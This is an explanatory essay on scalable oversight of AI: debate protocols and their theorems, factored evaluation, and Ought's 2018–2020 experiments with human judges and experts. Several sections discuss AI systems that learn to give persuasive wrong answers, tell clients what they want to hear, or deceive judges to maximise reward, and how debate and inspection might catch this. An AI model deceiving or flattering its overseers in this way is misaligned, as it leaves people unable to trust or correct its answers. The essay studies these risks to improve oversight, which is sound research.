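A debater needs a statement that holds up against every possible reply. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debaters can settle any question in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is much larger than NP.

A judge can settle a dispute about how many primes lie below one million without counting them. The true total is 78,498, but suppose Alice claims 78,500. She must also say how many lie in the lower and upper halves of the range. The true counts are 41,538 and 36,960, so at least one of hers is false, and Bob identifies a false one. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part. After about 20 rounds of this, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge just has to check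 that each pair of counts adds up to Alice's earlier figure, then test that one number. If Alice had started with the true total, Bob would have had no false count to challenge.

The theorem assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues called the comparison with human judges an analogy. If human judges fall below some threshold of reliability, the PSPACE argument doesn't apply to them.

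### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues ran their experiment on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise digits from a few bright pixels chosen at random. It identified 59.4% of digits correctly from six pixels and 48.2% from four.

Two players could see the whole image. One claimed the true digit, the other claimed a false one, and they took turns revealing bright pixels to the judge. The judge then chose whichever of the two digits fitted those pixels better. The honest player won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge chose any wrong one, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. About half of the improvement with six pixels, and more than two thirds with four, therefore came from making the liar commit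 to one digit in advance.

The players couldn't show the judge a false pixel, and they searched for good moves with full access to the judge instead of learning to debate. Their advantage was also in information rather than reasoning, since they saw an image that the judge didn't. The lying player sometimes succeeded, for example by convincing the judge that a 5 was an 8. An honest player could have refuted this by showing a dark pixel where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rules allowed players to show only bright ones.

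Irving and colleagues also built a game for people, in which two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and could reveal only one pixel to the judge. If the honest debater says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, the liar might call it a blade of grass. But then there should be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so the liar has to invent something else. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in informal games, but they left formal tests with human judges to later work.

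### Limiting the honest side's work

The theory behind these oversight procedures has since advanced further than their practical use. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such procedures in production.

A weakness of the 2018 theorem was that an honest debater might need an impossibly long time to find the winning reply. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed procedures in which the honest side does little more work than solving the task requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, one system writes out every step of its work and the other points to a step it considers wrong. The judge checks only that step, so with a competent critic, the judge can find a single bad page among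 10,000 without reading the rest.

They also explain why one system wouldn't be enough. Complexity theorists had already proved that a single untrusted prover can convince a fast checker of any true answer to a PSPACE problem by answering the checker's random questions. That proof requires an exact mathematical definition of the problem, so it fails if the checker has to consult a black box, such as a person's opinion on whether a clause in a contract is fair. Competition between two systems makes efficient checking possible even with a black box.

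Since people don't always agree, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for human judgements that vary at random. One of their examples is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The first system leaves out a study and predicts that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the second system objects, the question goes to human raters, and the first system wins if the share of raters who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

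This version works well only if small shifts in people's judgements have a limited effect on the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues express the limit as a number K. If the probability of each judgement shifts by at most 1 percentage point, the probability of the final conclusion changes by less than K points. The number of human judgements needed grows with K² but not with the length of the work. Even when K is 1, a dispute over one human judgement takes about 20 million answers from raters with the constants in the published procedure. A system wins at least 60% of the time when defending a true claim and at most 40% when defending a false one, and repeating the debate widens the gap.

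The theorems assume that a person with enough time could have judged the whole argument correctly, step by step. They treat human judgements as the definition of a right answer and assume that the debaters can predict them very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens when judges are simply wrong about some questions. They also left open how to handle work that has no written argument short enough for people to check. (A related difficulty is that of obfuscated arguments, whose flaws an honest debater can't find in a reasonable time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a different procedure to deal with these.)

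### Debaters who don't yet know what convinces the judge

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that this line of theory is wrong to assume that an AI's advantage over people lies in solving harder computational problems. Physical computers probably all face much the same limits, so even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of NP problems, let alone PSPACE ones. When the protein-folding system AlphaFold appears to solve a problem of this difficulty, it has probably learned regularities in the proteins that nature produces. An AI's advantage may instead lie mostly in facts it has learned. Lechner and colleagues also object that the earlier proofs concern debaters who already know how the judge decides, whereas a system in training has to learn this.

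In their model, a new yes-or-no question arrives in each round. One debater, the Proposer, answers it and then exchanges arguments with the other, the Responder. The judge then announces which answer the debate supports. The debaters see this verdict but never the true answer. At the start they know a set of rules that the judge might follow, but not which one the judge actually follows. Under any of these rules, the right answer always has a winning defence, though the debaters may not know what it is. The measure of performance is how often the Proposer's answer is wrong.

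If the two debaters compete during training, the Responder can't win when the Proposer is right and argues well, so counting all the Responder's defeats doesn't distinguish good Responders from bad ones. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the defeats that a debater could have avoided. They prove that the Proposer's wrong answers never outnumber the two debaters' avoidable defeats combined.

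Even with this improvement, competing debaters can fail where cooperating ones succeed. In Lechner and colleagues' example, the judge always announces the right answer to one special question, whatever anyone argues. The answer to every other question is "no", but only one of two arguments will defend it, and the debaters don't know which. Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, because the judge's first verdict on the special question shows them the right answer. A competing Proposer can't avoid losing half its debates in the worst case, when all the questions are new and it has to guess which argument works. A Proposer that also keeps guessing on the special question does no worse than this, so it counts as optimal by the worst-case standard, even though it answers wrongly half the time if the special question comes up every time.

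The example is less damaging to debate than it may seem. A competing Proposer that remembered the judge's last verdict would also stop making mistakes on the special question. Competition doesn't force anyone to adopt the foolish strategy that the worst-case standard permits. Cooperation also requires both debaters to want the Proposer to be right. A self-interested expert wants a favourable verdict, and the training was meant to give it an interest in the truth.

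The result on unreliable judges is more worrying. Let d be the lowest limit on mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee when every verdict is right. Lechner and colleagues prove that for some sets of judging rules, k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to dk. They also prove that cooperating debaters can always keep the expected number at or below 16dk.

Suppose the same question comes up repeatedly and there are 40 possible arguments. If the answer is "yes", exactly one of them proves it, and if the answer is "no", none does. The debaters can try two arguments per debate, so with a perfect judge they know the answer after 20 debates. If they alternate between "yes" and "no" until then, they make 10 mistakes. Now suppose the judge may overlook the decisive argument up to 100 times. To be sure of the answer, the debaters have to try every argument 101 times, which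 takes 2,020 debates, and they will be wrong in about 1,000 of them. By contrast, in ordinary online learning, where the learner is told the answer after each guess, 100 false labels add little more than 100 mistakes.

These are worst cases, in which the wrong verdicts occur where they do the most harm. Random errors would probably do less damage. But a judge could realistically fail to appreciate one decisive argument consistently, and training might then never produce the right answer.

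### When the person checks wrongly

The theorem in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for a human reviewer who may carry out checks badly. It covers claims that are true or false regardless of what people think. A single language model defends the claim, and the reviewer asks for details and checks them one at a time. The reviewer accepts the claim once enough checks pass, and rejects it if one fails or the rounds run out first.

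Suppose a model claims to have multiplied two large matrices (tables of numbers). A reviewer can check the product with Freivalds' test, which multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compares the results. This takes much less work than repeating the multiplication and catches a wrong product at least half the time, so a wrong product has at most about a 3% chance of passing five independent tests.

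If the reviewer overlooks one mismatch in ten, a wrong product's chance of passing all five tests rises to 5%. If the reviewer also reports a mismatch in one of every ten tests that have none, a correct product passes all five only 59% of the time. With 20 tests, a wrong product has almost no chance of passing, but a correct one passes only 12% of the time, so adding checks rejects more true claims as well as more false ones.

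Splitting a review into small checks helps only if each check becomes easy enough to make up for the number of checks. Zhang and colleagues worked out when this happens for a reviewer with a fixed amount of effort. In their matrix example, five random tests met the targets for both kinds of error, while direct multiplication with the same effort didn't. They assumed, rather than measured, how demanding each task would be for a person.

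Their guarantee also requires a known minimum chance that each check will expose a false claim, however cleverly the model responds. There is such a minimum for matrix products and for a conference schedule, where the reviewer can pick a requirement at random and compare it with the records. It is hard to see how anyone could establish one for the claim that a board game is great. In their simulations on two sets of difficult questions, a second language model acted as the reviewer. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. No people took part, so the simulations can't be used to estimate how often a human reviewer would make mistakes when checking.

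## The 2019 argument from human experts to AI

In 2019, AI systems could not answer complex questions in ordinary language, so nobody could use them to test whether a weak judge can supervise a strong expert. Ought and Christiano instead approached the problem through self-interested human experts, who they thought were in much the same position as an AI system in training.

### Whether to have eye surgery

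Stuhlmüller's main example was a person who wears glasses and wonders whether to have laser eye surgery. A good answer depends on facts, such as the risk of complications, and on how much this person minds wearing glasses. Doctors, former patients and eventually machines may know far more about the question than the person who asks it. Stuhlmüller asked his audience to imagine that these experts care only about the score the client gives their answer, and to consider whether the client could arrange things so that they were as helpful as experts who really cared.

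One expert says no, because the risks outweigh the benefits. Another says yes, because over ten years the operation will pay for itself in avoided costs and saved time. The client doesn't know which answer to reward and can't check all of the experts' reasoning. Even the outcome would be hard to interpret, since a patient who is happy with the operation after ten years still wouldn't know how those years would have gone with glasses.

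Some related questions are much easier to judge. Suppose the client asks which factors people discuss in the ten most relevant Reddit posts. One expert answers "appearance, cost, risk of complications" and another "fraud, cancer risk". The client can read the ten posts and reward the better summary.

Factored evaluation starts with questions like this and uses the answers to help judge broader ones. The client can't initially judge a list of the factors that matter for the decision, but may be able to after getting reliable answers about the Reddit posts and the latest clinical trial. With a reliable list, the client can ask how glasses and surgery compare on each factor, and then which choice follows from the comparison. Ought left open which kinds of question this works for. The last step looks especially hard because no document contains the answer. It depends on how the client weighs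 a small chance of lasting harm against years of convenience, and an expert could slant the advice at that point without misreporting any facts.

### The argument in numbered steps

Written out as premises and conclusions, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training adjusts an AI system to score well on a measurable objective. At best, the system then behaves like an expert whose pay depends on that score.
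2. On an open-ended task, nobody can measure success directly, so the score is a judge's verdict.
3. If the judge can't tell a good answer from a plausible bad one, an expert who cares only about the verdict has no reason to give the good one.
4. Training on such verdicts therefore gives a system no reason to be helpful on these tasks, unless someone finds a procedure that makes the verdicts depend on quality.
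5. Self-interested human experts are at least as easy to reward well as AI systems. If no procedure makes them helpful, training superhuman systems on open-ended tasks will be hard too.

Christiano stated the first step almost in these words. By "at best" he meant setting aside the danger that training produces a system with its own goals, different from the objective. Stuhlmüller gave the second step in his talk and notes, and raised the third as a question. The fourth follows from the first three, and both men came close to stating it. In his notes, Stuhlmüller described solving the delegation problem as critical to aligning machine-learning systems, and Christiano wrote that finding an objective that makes experts reveal what they know seemed like a critical step in AI alignment.

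The fifth step is a reconstruction, because the claim that human experts are the easier case does not appear in the talk, the notes or Christiano's appeal for support. These sources describe a problem that people and machines share, one of mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested participants to a desired result. But Christiano wanted the experiments with people to work well at scale before AI systems became capable enough to take part. This order makes most sense if failure with people would be a warning about AI.

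Other accounts from the period give parts of the argument. In a summary of the talk, Ought (2019) wrote that people know how to train machine learning systems only when they have clear metrics or can easily give feedback. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes the experiments as a study of how a weak judge can supervise experts who know more and have more time to think.

### What it costs to make honesty pay

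A small model with invented numbers can illustrate the third step. Suppose the client pays an expert a fee r for an answer the client accepts and nothing for one the client rejects. The client accepts a right answer with probability p and a plausible wrong one with probability q. Finding the right answer costs the expert €20 more in effort. An expert who cares only about money does at least as well by being honest if

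r × (p − q) ≥ 20.

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Smallest fee that makes honesty worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | €25 |
| 60% | 40% | €100 |
| 51% | 49% | €1,000 |
| 50% | 50% | No fee is enough |
| 40% | 60% | No fee is enough |

When the client prefers wrong answers, raising the fee gives the expert more incentive to provide one. With the 40% and 60% in the last row, the wrong answer is €40 more profitable than the right one at a fee of €100, and €220 more profitable at a fee of €1,000. Fines don't solve this problem, because only the difference between what the expert gets for an accepted answer and for a rejected one matters. Paying €50 for an accepted answer and charging €50 for a rejected one has the same effect as a fee of €100.

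Occasional checks can help a lot, as they did with scoring rules for forecasts. Suppose the client accepts right and wrong answers equally often, half the time, but can establish the truth in one case in ten and then pays only for a right answer. A fee of €200 now makes honesty worthwhile. But if the client accepts 60% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones when it can't check, checking one case in ten isn't enough at any fee, because wrong answers are still paid more often overall. The client would have to check more than one case in six.

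A system in training isn't penalised for effort, but right answers can still be harder for it to find than plausible wrong ones. If judges accept both equally often, the reward favours neither, and the system tends to keep its earlier behaviour. If judges prefer the wrong ones, stronger training makes wrong answers more frequent, as in the earlier example of a persuasive but mistaken medical answer. Factored evaluation and debate are meant to widen the gap between p and q, which changing the size of the reward can't do.

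### What failure with human experts would imply

If researchers try for years to find a way of rewarding human experts and fail, what this reveals about AI depends on why they failed. If the participants got bored or the judges had only ten minutes, it reveals very little. If patient judges still couldn't choose between two clear explanations, the outlook for AI is worse, because its judges would also be people. Replacing a human expert with a machine changes the expert's motives and abilities but doesn't make the judge better at following an argument.

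The failure of one procedure doesn't prove that others will fail. If factored evaluation failed, debate might still work. No list of failures can prove that every possible procedure will fail, but ten failures with different causes would be fairly strong evidence of it, and stronger evidence than ten failed variations on the same idea.

Stuhlmüller's method also complicates the inference from failure. He wanted to assume as little as possible about experts, so that a successful procedure would work for many kinds of people and machines. But he said this was only a starting point, and that researchers would probably have to assume eventually more than that an expert maximises a score. A failure under these minimal assumptions might therefore mean only that a procedure needs to use something more specific about the expert.

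Success with human experts would give less reason for confidence about AI than it might appear, because the experts might have been decent people or known only slightly more than the judge. Christiano hoped that developers might eventually train AI systems to replace the people in Ought's experiments, but he expected to learn enough along the way to substantially revise the scheme or reject it.

Failure with people also doesn't show that useful help from AI is impossible. People often rely on experts whose interests differ from theirs. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) give the example of a financial adviser who charges fees that clients would rather not pay but makes better investments than they would. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a client should be willing to hand over every possible decision only if learning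 the adviser's beliefs and values would lead the client to rank the options as the adviser does. Handing over one kind of decision requires much less agreement.

In one of their examples, two outcomes seem equally likely to the client, who can win or lose 1 point by betting on one of them. The adviser always gives the true outcome a probability of at least 80%. A client choosing alone would gain nothing on average, while the adviser would win the point every time. The client would therefore benefit from letting the adviser choose, even if the adviser kept a third of the point. But the client needs some estimate of how accurate and well-meaning the adviser is, and on questions where nobody ever learns the answer, there is no record of the adviser's results to base it on.

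### Which experts are easier to supervise?

Failure with people is a warning about AI only if people are easier to supervise, and several features of AI systems could make them the easier case. For example, a developer can ask a system the same question a thousand times without any run remembering the others. In the eye-surgery example, the developer could tell half of the copies that the client longs for the operation and the other half that the client dreads it, then ask all of them for the complication rate. If the two groups give different rates, the system is telling clients what they want to hear. A human surgeon would notice being asked the same question again. Repetition won't expose an error that every copy makes.

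Debate also suits AI systems better than human experts because a system can argue against a copy of itself, which has the same ability. Human experts are rarely equally skilled, so if two doctors debate, the worse doctor may win by being the better speaker. Developers can also record what happens inside a system while it produces an answer, in far more detail than anyone could for a human expert, but this helps only if they know what to look for.

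A system might also carry habits over from questions that judges can check to questions they can't. Rewarding it thousands of times for accurate answers about Reddit posts may also make it more accurate about surgery. (In later experiments where weak models supervised stronger ones, this sometimes partly worked.) *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* proposes training AI systems to seek the truth, but notes that training on easy tasks might not generalise to hard ones. A human expert could likewise be honest only when the client can check. To behave this way, a system would have to recognise which questions its judges can check, and a very capable system probably could.

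Unlike an expert who cares only about money, some AI systems may already tend to be helpful before any judge scores them, because developers often first train them to imitate good answers that people wrote. If judges then reward right and wrong answers equally, the reward gives the system no particular push away from that tendency.

Other differences make human experts an easier case than AI systems. A surgeon has a reputation to protect, may be sued after a bad operation, and usually doesn't want to hurt anyone. In the laboratory experiments on credence goods, liability did more than any other factor to keep sellers honest, but an AI system has no money of its own to lose in a lawsuit.

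Even Ought's experiments relied partly on conscience. When an audience member asked how the experts were motivated to give the right answer, Stuhlmüller said that Ought rewarded one expert for tricking the judge but simply told the other to be accurate and honest. He said the honest expert should earn a reward too in the long run, but for now Ought relied on participants "just doing the right thing". If a judge in such an experiment picks the honest answer, this shows that the judge can recognise good help when it is offered, but not that payment alone would have produced that help.

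Training also gives an AI system many more chances than a person has to find a judge's weaknesses. A dishonest surgeon may learn a few persuasive phrases over a career, while a system in training tries thousands of answers. Each answer that judges overrate makes similar answers more likely, even if nothing in the system resembles an intention to deceive. The knowledge gap between doctor and patient may also be small compared with the gap between a superhuman system and any person.

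On balance, the argument from human experts to AI is most convincing for systems that developers train only on judges' verdicts. It gets weaker the more developers use repeated questioning, equally matched opponents, inspection or training on checkable questions, since people judging human experts have had few of these opportunities. But anyone who relies on these methods has to show that they work when the judge knows much less than the system.

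### Does a system want its reward?

The first step of the argument treats reward as something an AI system wants, as an expert wants a wage. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, rejected this view in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). He argued that a reward changes a system by strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action. The system doesn't have to know about the reward or pursue it. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is processing information about rubbish and bins, so training probably strengthens a tendency to put rubbish in bins rather than a desire for someone to press the button.

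If Turner is right, a trained system could be better than the expert in the first step. A system rewarded for good advice on simple medical questions might acquire a tendency to give good advice. It would then keep giving good advice on questions where a judge couldn't tell good advice from bad, whereas a surgeon who wanted only the fee would have no reason to.

Training on bad verdicts is still a problem. If judges reward a persuasive wrong answer, training strengthens whatever produced it, and the system ends up misleading people even if it never wanted their approval. The third and fourth steps therefore still hold in a slightly different form. Where judges can't tell good answers from bad ones, their rewards don't push the system towards good answers, whatever the system wants.

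Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, was more inclined to expect that a powerful system would do whatever earned the most reward, including deceiving its judges. In an appendix on the blog Cold Takes, she described evidence that would count against this. A researcher would design training that should favour something a model can do, for example by rewarding it each time it approaches a red object. The researcher would then have to predict that the model would do another specific thing instead, such as approach purple objects, and show that it did. Cotra expected most people, including those much more optimistic than she was, to think such results very hard to produce.

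Her test doesn't fully settle the question. A model that learns to approach red objects might be seeking reward or might just have a habit of approaching them, and in that training the two look the same. They lead to different behavior when the system could get more reward by misleading the judge. In Turner's account, much depends on whether the system ever tries this during training, since reward can strengthen only what the system does. Long training with fallible judges makes it more likely that a system will happen to give a misleading answer that is rewarded.

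### When institutions do get good work from experts

People rely on experts all the time, often with good results. In the discussion of his appeal, Christiano suggested that institutions basically always depend on at least one of three conditions:

- They have experts they can trust, or the client understands the area.
- Someone they trust can at least follow the experts' reasoning when the experts explain it properly.
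- They can observe outcomes and see what works in the long run.

He didn't really know of any institution that did well without at least one of these. A person considering eye surgery may have all three. Their sister might be a doctor, their family doctor could follow a specialist's explanation, and hospitals can count complications across thousands of operations. The patient can learn much more from these counts than from their own outcome, which is only one case and comes too late to help with the decision.

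Christiano thought these conditions held reasonably well at the time but seemed to break down quickly with powerful AI. If a system knows more than anyone about a question, no human expert can stand in for it. Its reasoning may be too long or too unfamiliar for anyone to follow, and the results of its advice may come too late. Factored evaluation and debate are meant to restore the second condition by dividing the reasoning into pieces that someone can follow.

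His observation about institutions is suggestive, but people would know of no successful examples even if some existed, because nobody can tell whether an institution does well if nobody understands the work, follows the reasoning or sees the outcome. The observation is still a good reason to be suspicious of any plan to use AI that meets none of the three conditions, because the people who carried it out could not tell if it had failed.

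### When the client doesn't know what to ask for

Ought focused on experts who might not want to help. Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, argued that a client's ignorance can ruin the work even if the expert means well. Wentworth begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can draw them, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

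An ignorant client may also hire the wrong person, since it takes some expertise to tell an expert from someone who is confident but incompetent. Wentworth applied this to RLHF, arguing that judges who aren't experts can't reliably reward expert thinking because they can't reliably recognise it. The client often doesn't notice the failure either, and so can't fix it by trying again.

In one of Wentworth's examples, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan. A colleague inspects the model's internals and finds that it is only predicting what text would usually follow such a question. Their boss is relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, and trusts the answer. The inspection is accurate, but the boss is wrong to trust the answer, because the text that would usually follow the question isn't a forecast of what the plan will do. Better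 software might prevent this mistake, but only if its designer already knew that people make it. Wentworth therefore mainly advised people who hope to hand alignment research to AI to learn more about alignment themselves, and he expected even partial knowledge to help.

In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Jonathan Paulson objected that its argument "proves way too much". Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, couldn't have designed an iPhone alone, yet Apple makes phones that work. Paulson thought clients succeed because they can often be confident that a job is done correctly without being able to do it themselves. Wentworth replied that most successful clients could have done each piece of the work themselves or were buying something fairly standard, such as a simple will. When patients can't judge a treatment, for example, other doctors have at least some idea of what should work. Wentworth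 also guessed that Steve Jobs could have done almost any single piece of the iPhone's design, but offered no evidence.

The commenter DirectedEvolution argued that clients need only a result they can recognise, a believable reward and someone able to earn it. John F. Kennedy didn't have to understand rockets to see whether astronauts had landed on the moon and come back. Louis XV couldn't have got a smallpox vaccine by offering a prize, because there was then no standard way to test whether a medicine worked. Wentworth accepted most of this. But a moon landing can be checked, so their agreement doesn't cover the open-ended tasks that worried Ought.

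Simon Fischer thought Wentworth's claim would imply that P equals NP. If people could delegate only work that they could do themselves, then every problem with an easily checked solution would also be easy to solve, which most computer scientists doubt. Wentworth answered that complexity theory begins with an exact statement of the problem. In practice, clients often fail before that point, because they haven't worked out what they want or the expert misunderstands them. The theorems about debate also leave out this difficulty, since they start from a well-defined question.

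In a later review of the essay, Vanessa Kosoy said that Wentworth had not fully engaged with the main hope behind delegating research, which is that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. If this were mostly false, someone who fully solved alignment couldn't convince most people that the solution was right, and Kosoy didn't think we live in such a world. She was less confident that AI companies would be careful enough, since a reckless company could ask its own AI about safety and follow the reckless plan it gave. Another commenter, aysja, pointed out that recognising good solutions probably gets harder as systems become more capable, because any part of a plan that people don't understand or can't measure may hide a failure.

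Steven Byrnes asked why Wentworth's argument should favour research by people, since people who can't recognise a good solution to alignment won't find one by working on it themselves either. Wentworth answered that people who want to delegate the problem usually haven't tried very hard to understand it. Holden Karnofsky disagreed, at least about himself. He wanted people to do alignment research now partly so that they would be better at directing AI systems later. He also thought that researchers who could succeed with a lot more time would be reasonably likely to succeed with many AI systems of roughly human ability. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that, as AI systems improve, it will become increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible not to rely on them for more and more decisions.

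The client's ignorance also matters more in some kinds of research than in others. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is most optimistic about work that people can evaluate by experiments or formal methods. It suggests using AI to do much of this work first, because the results could help people automate the rest safely. It expects more trouble with research that resembles philosophy or forecasts of the distant future, where it judges people's record to be worse. People also disagree about which experts to trust in these fields, so a client who wants to check an AI system's answer may not know whom to ask.

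## Experiments with human experts, 2018 to 2020

To test whether a weak judge can supervise experts, a researcher needs questions that the judge can't answer but the researcher can. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed experiments with a human judge and two human experts who play the part of the AI systems. Researchers could then learn which judges and which rules work before AI systems were able to take part.

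Irving and Askell wanted questions with a known right answer, a plausible wrong one, and a proof too long for one expert to write out. The judge also had to be able to check something, which rules out questions like the result of a coin toss that only the debaters saw. They also didn't want honest experts to win merely because people are bad at lying. In the game with a hidden photograph of a cat or a dog, for example, a judge could give each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. A person struggles to invent details that fast, but an AI system might not.

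A trial also has to show that honesty is the winning strategy, not just that honest people usually win. If researchers pick debaters at random, the liars may lose only because they lack practice. Irving and Askell suggested training debaters and keeping the ones who win most often, though someone might still discover a better way to lie.

In one of the researchers' own informal trials, two debaters argued about a question in theoretical computer science, and a layperson who was present picked the dishonest debater. The layperson had misunderstood the question, but the honest debater didn't notice the mistake and so didn't correct it. In the next debate, the researchers let a judge ask questions throughout.

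### From dividing the work to dividing the judging

Ought began by asking people to produce answers in small pieces. In mid-2018, it had two prototype programs for this, which it had tried only informally with one user at a time. Late that year, it ran seven one-hour sessions, each with 7 to 10 people from AI research organisations. In most sessions, participants worked on reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, and each person usually had 90 seconds for one small part. A question that takes one reader 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least one to two hours, so the groups finished only a few.

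In a second series, people took turns at mathematical programming puzzles, each working for ten minutes and leaving notes for the next person. They made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles and solved 4. Ought treated both series as practice in running experiments and hesitated to conclude anything about whether hard thinking can be divided.

In March 2019, Ought switched from dividing up the work of producing answers to dividing up the work of evaluating them. For example, instead of asking participants to list all the nouns in a sentence, an experimenter would ask whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer. Ought gave several reasons for the change. If experts can already produce good answers, nobody has to rebuild those answers from small pieces. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Producing any interesting answer piecemeal had also required enormous numbers of subtasks. Finally,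 a worked example shows a system what to do but not how bad a different answer would be, whereas a procedure for judging answers supplies a reward.

### An aircraft carrier made of ice

In a 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller showed how factored evaluation works using Project Habakkuk, a plan Britain considered during the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from a frozen mixture of wood pulp and water. Two experts have read the Wikipedia article about the plan. The judge hasn't, and has to decide whether, according to the article, it could have worked.

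| Question | One answer | The other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Could Project Habakkuk have worked? | No, the approach had fundamental problems | Yes, if military commanders hadn't opposed it |
| The television programme *MythBusters* built a boat from the material. How strong an argument is that? | Other claims refute it | It is a strong argument |
| Did the programme's makers doubt that it would work at full size? | Yes: they built a small boat but doubted that anyone could build an aircraft carrier | No: they concluded that the material was bulletproof |

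The judge can't choose between the answers in the first row, so asks subquestions. Each subquestion goes to a new judge, who sees only that question and its two answers and can ask further subquestions. In the last row, the experts support their answers with quotations from the article, and the judge can see that only one quotation addresses the question. The results then go back to the earlier judges. The makers did doubt it, so the argument from the small boat is weak, and the first judge has a reason to choose "no".

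If judges reliably reward the right answer in the last row, an expert has a reason to answer that question honestly. Judges can then use that answer to reward the right answer in the row above, and so on up to the top. An expert who lies in the top row has to defend the lie in a lower row, where it should be easier to expose.

The steps between the rows still take judgement. A television crew's doubts are fairly weak evidence about what wartime engineers could have built. That hardly matters here, because the question is about what the article implies. Ought deliberately started with questions that have right and wrong answers and planned to move later to questions about what people should do.

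### Judges who could read 650 characters

By October 2019, Ought had turned this into a game with strict limits. A typical question was what a critic for the music magazine Pitchfork thought of an album. Two experts read the whole review. One answered honestly, and the other gave a wrong answer meant to fool the judge. The judge could read at most 650 characters, or roughly 100 words, and ask up to six questions. Each question went to another judge under the same rules. Experts could lie about anything except the wording of quotations and their position in the review.

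Ought had expected participants to develop good strategies as they tried to win, but they mostly found tactics that suited the rules of the game or the style of music reviews. Ought wanted methods that would also work elsewhere. One proposal was to split each answer into separate claims and ask for evidence on each. Another was to ask the experts what procedure the judge should use to compare the answers, and follow it. Ought considered none of the proposals sufficient alone. It concluded that a few people would have to work intensively on strategies, preferably people with some training in probability and logic.

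The games also took too long. If every judge asks six questions, the first level has 6 questions, the second has 36 and the third has 216. In one extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months without reaching a verdict. Ought then introduced a version in which the two experts agreed on a single line of questions to pursue and accepted each other's answers on the rest. Participants also made ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a question, so Ought planned to give the same task to several people and let them vote.

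Ought acknowledged that it had not shown that factored evaluation worked reliably, even on music reviews. For AI, the delays matter less than the other difficulties, since machines might complete 195 assignments in minutes. The lack of good strategies is more worrying, because being able to ask questions does little to help a judge who doesn't know what to ask.

### Claims about film reviews

Ought's next experiment no longer relied on judges to find good questions. An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and made a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations that might undermine each step.

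In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. It collected 2,722 judgements, including those on simpler versions of the same arguments. No judge saw the review or the whole argument. Some judges read a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others read the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. The procedure accepted a claim only if every step of its argument passed.

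A step passes if the estimate at a chosen percentile of the judges' estimates is above a chosen threshold. Ought got its best result with the 1st percentile, which is practically the lowest estimate, and a threshold of 23%. A step therefore failed if even one judge thought it very unlikely.

| | Procedure accepts the claim | Procedure rejects the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 10 | 14 |
| Claim is false | 1 | 24 |

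From these counts:

Precision (accepted claims that are true) = 10 / 11 ≈ 0.91

Recall (true claims that the procedure accepts) = 10 / 24 ≈ 0.42

Accuracy (correct verdicts) = 34 / 49 ≈ 0.69

Ought cared most about precision because it mainly wanted to avoid endorsing false claims. The procedure's precision looks good, but it came from rejecting most claims, including more than half of the true ones. Rejecting all 49 claims unread would have been correct for 25 of them, or 51%.

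Ought also chose these settings after seeing the data, so as to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80%. It published the results of three other settings for comparison:

| Estimate that counts | Must exceed | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Median | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

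If Ought had decided in advance to use the median and a threshold of 75%, it would have got 27 of the 49 verdicts right, only two more than by rejecting everything. Choosing settings after seeing the results can make even useless judgements look informative. When judges saw only the claim, without any evidence, the best settings still gave an accuracy of 0.55. With only 49 arguments, 34 correct verdicts would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 0.56 to 0.80, even if Ought had fixed its best settings beforehand.

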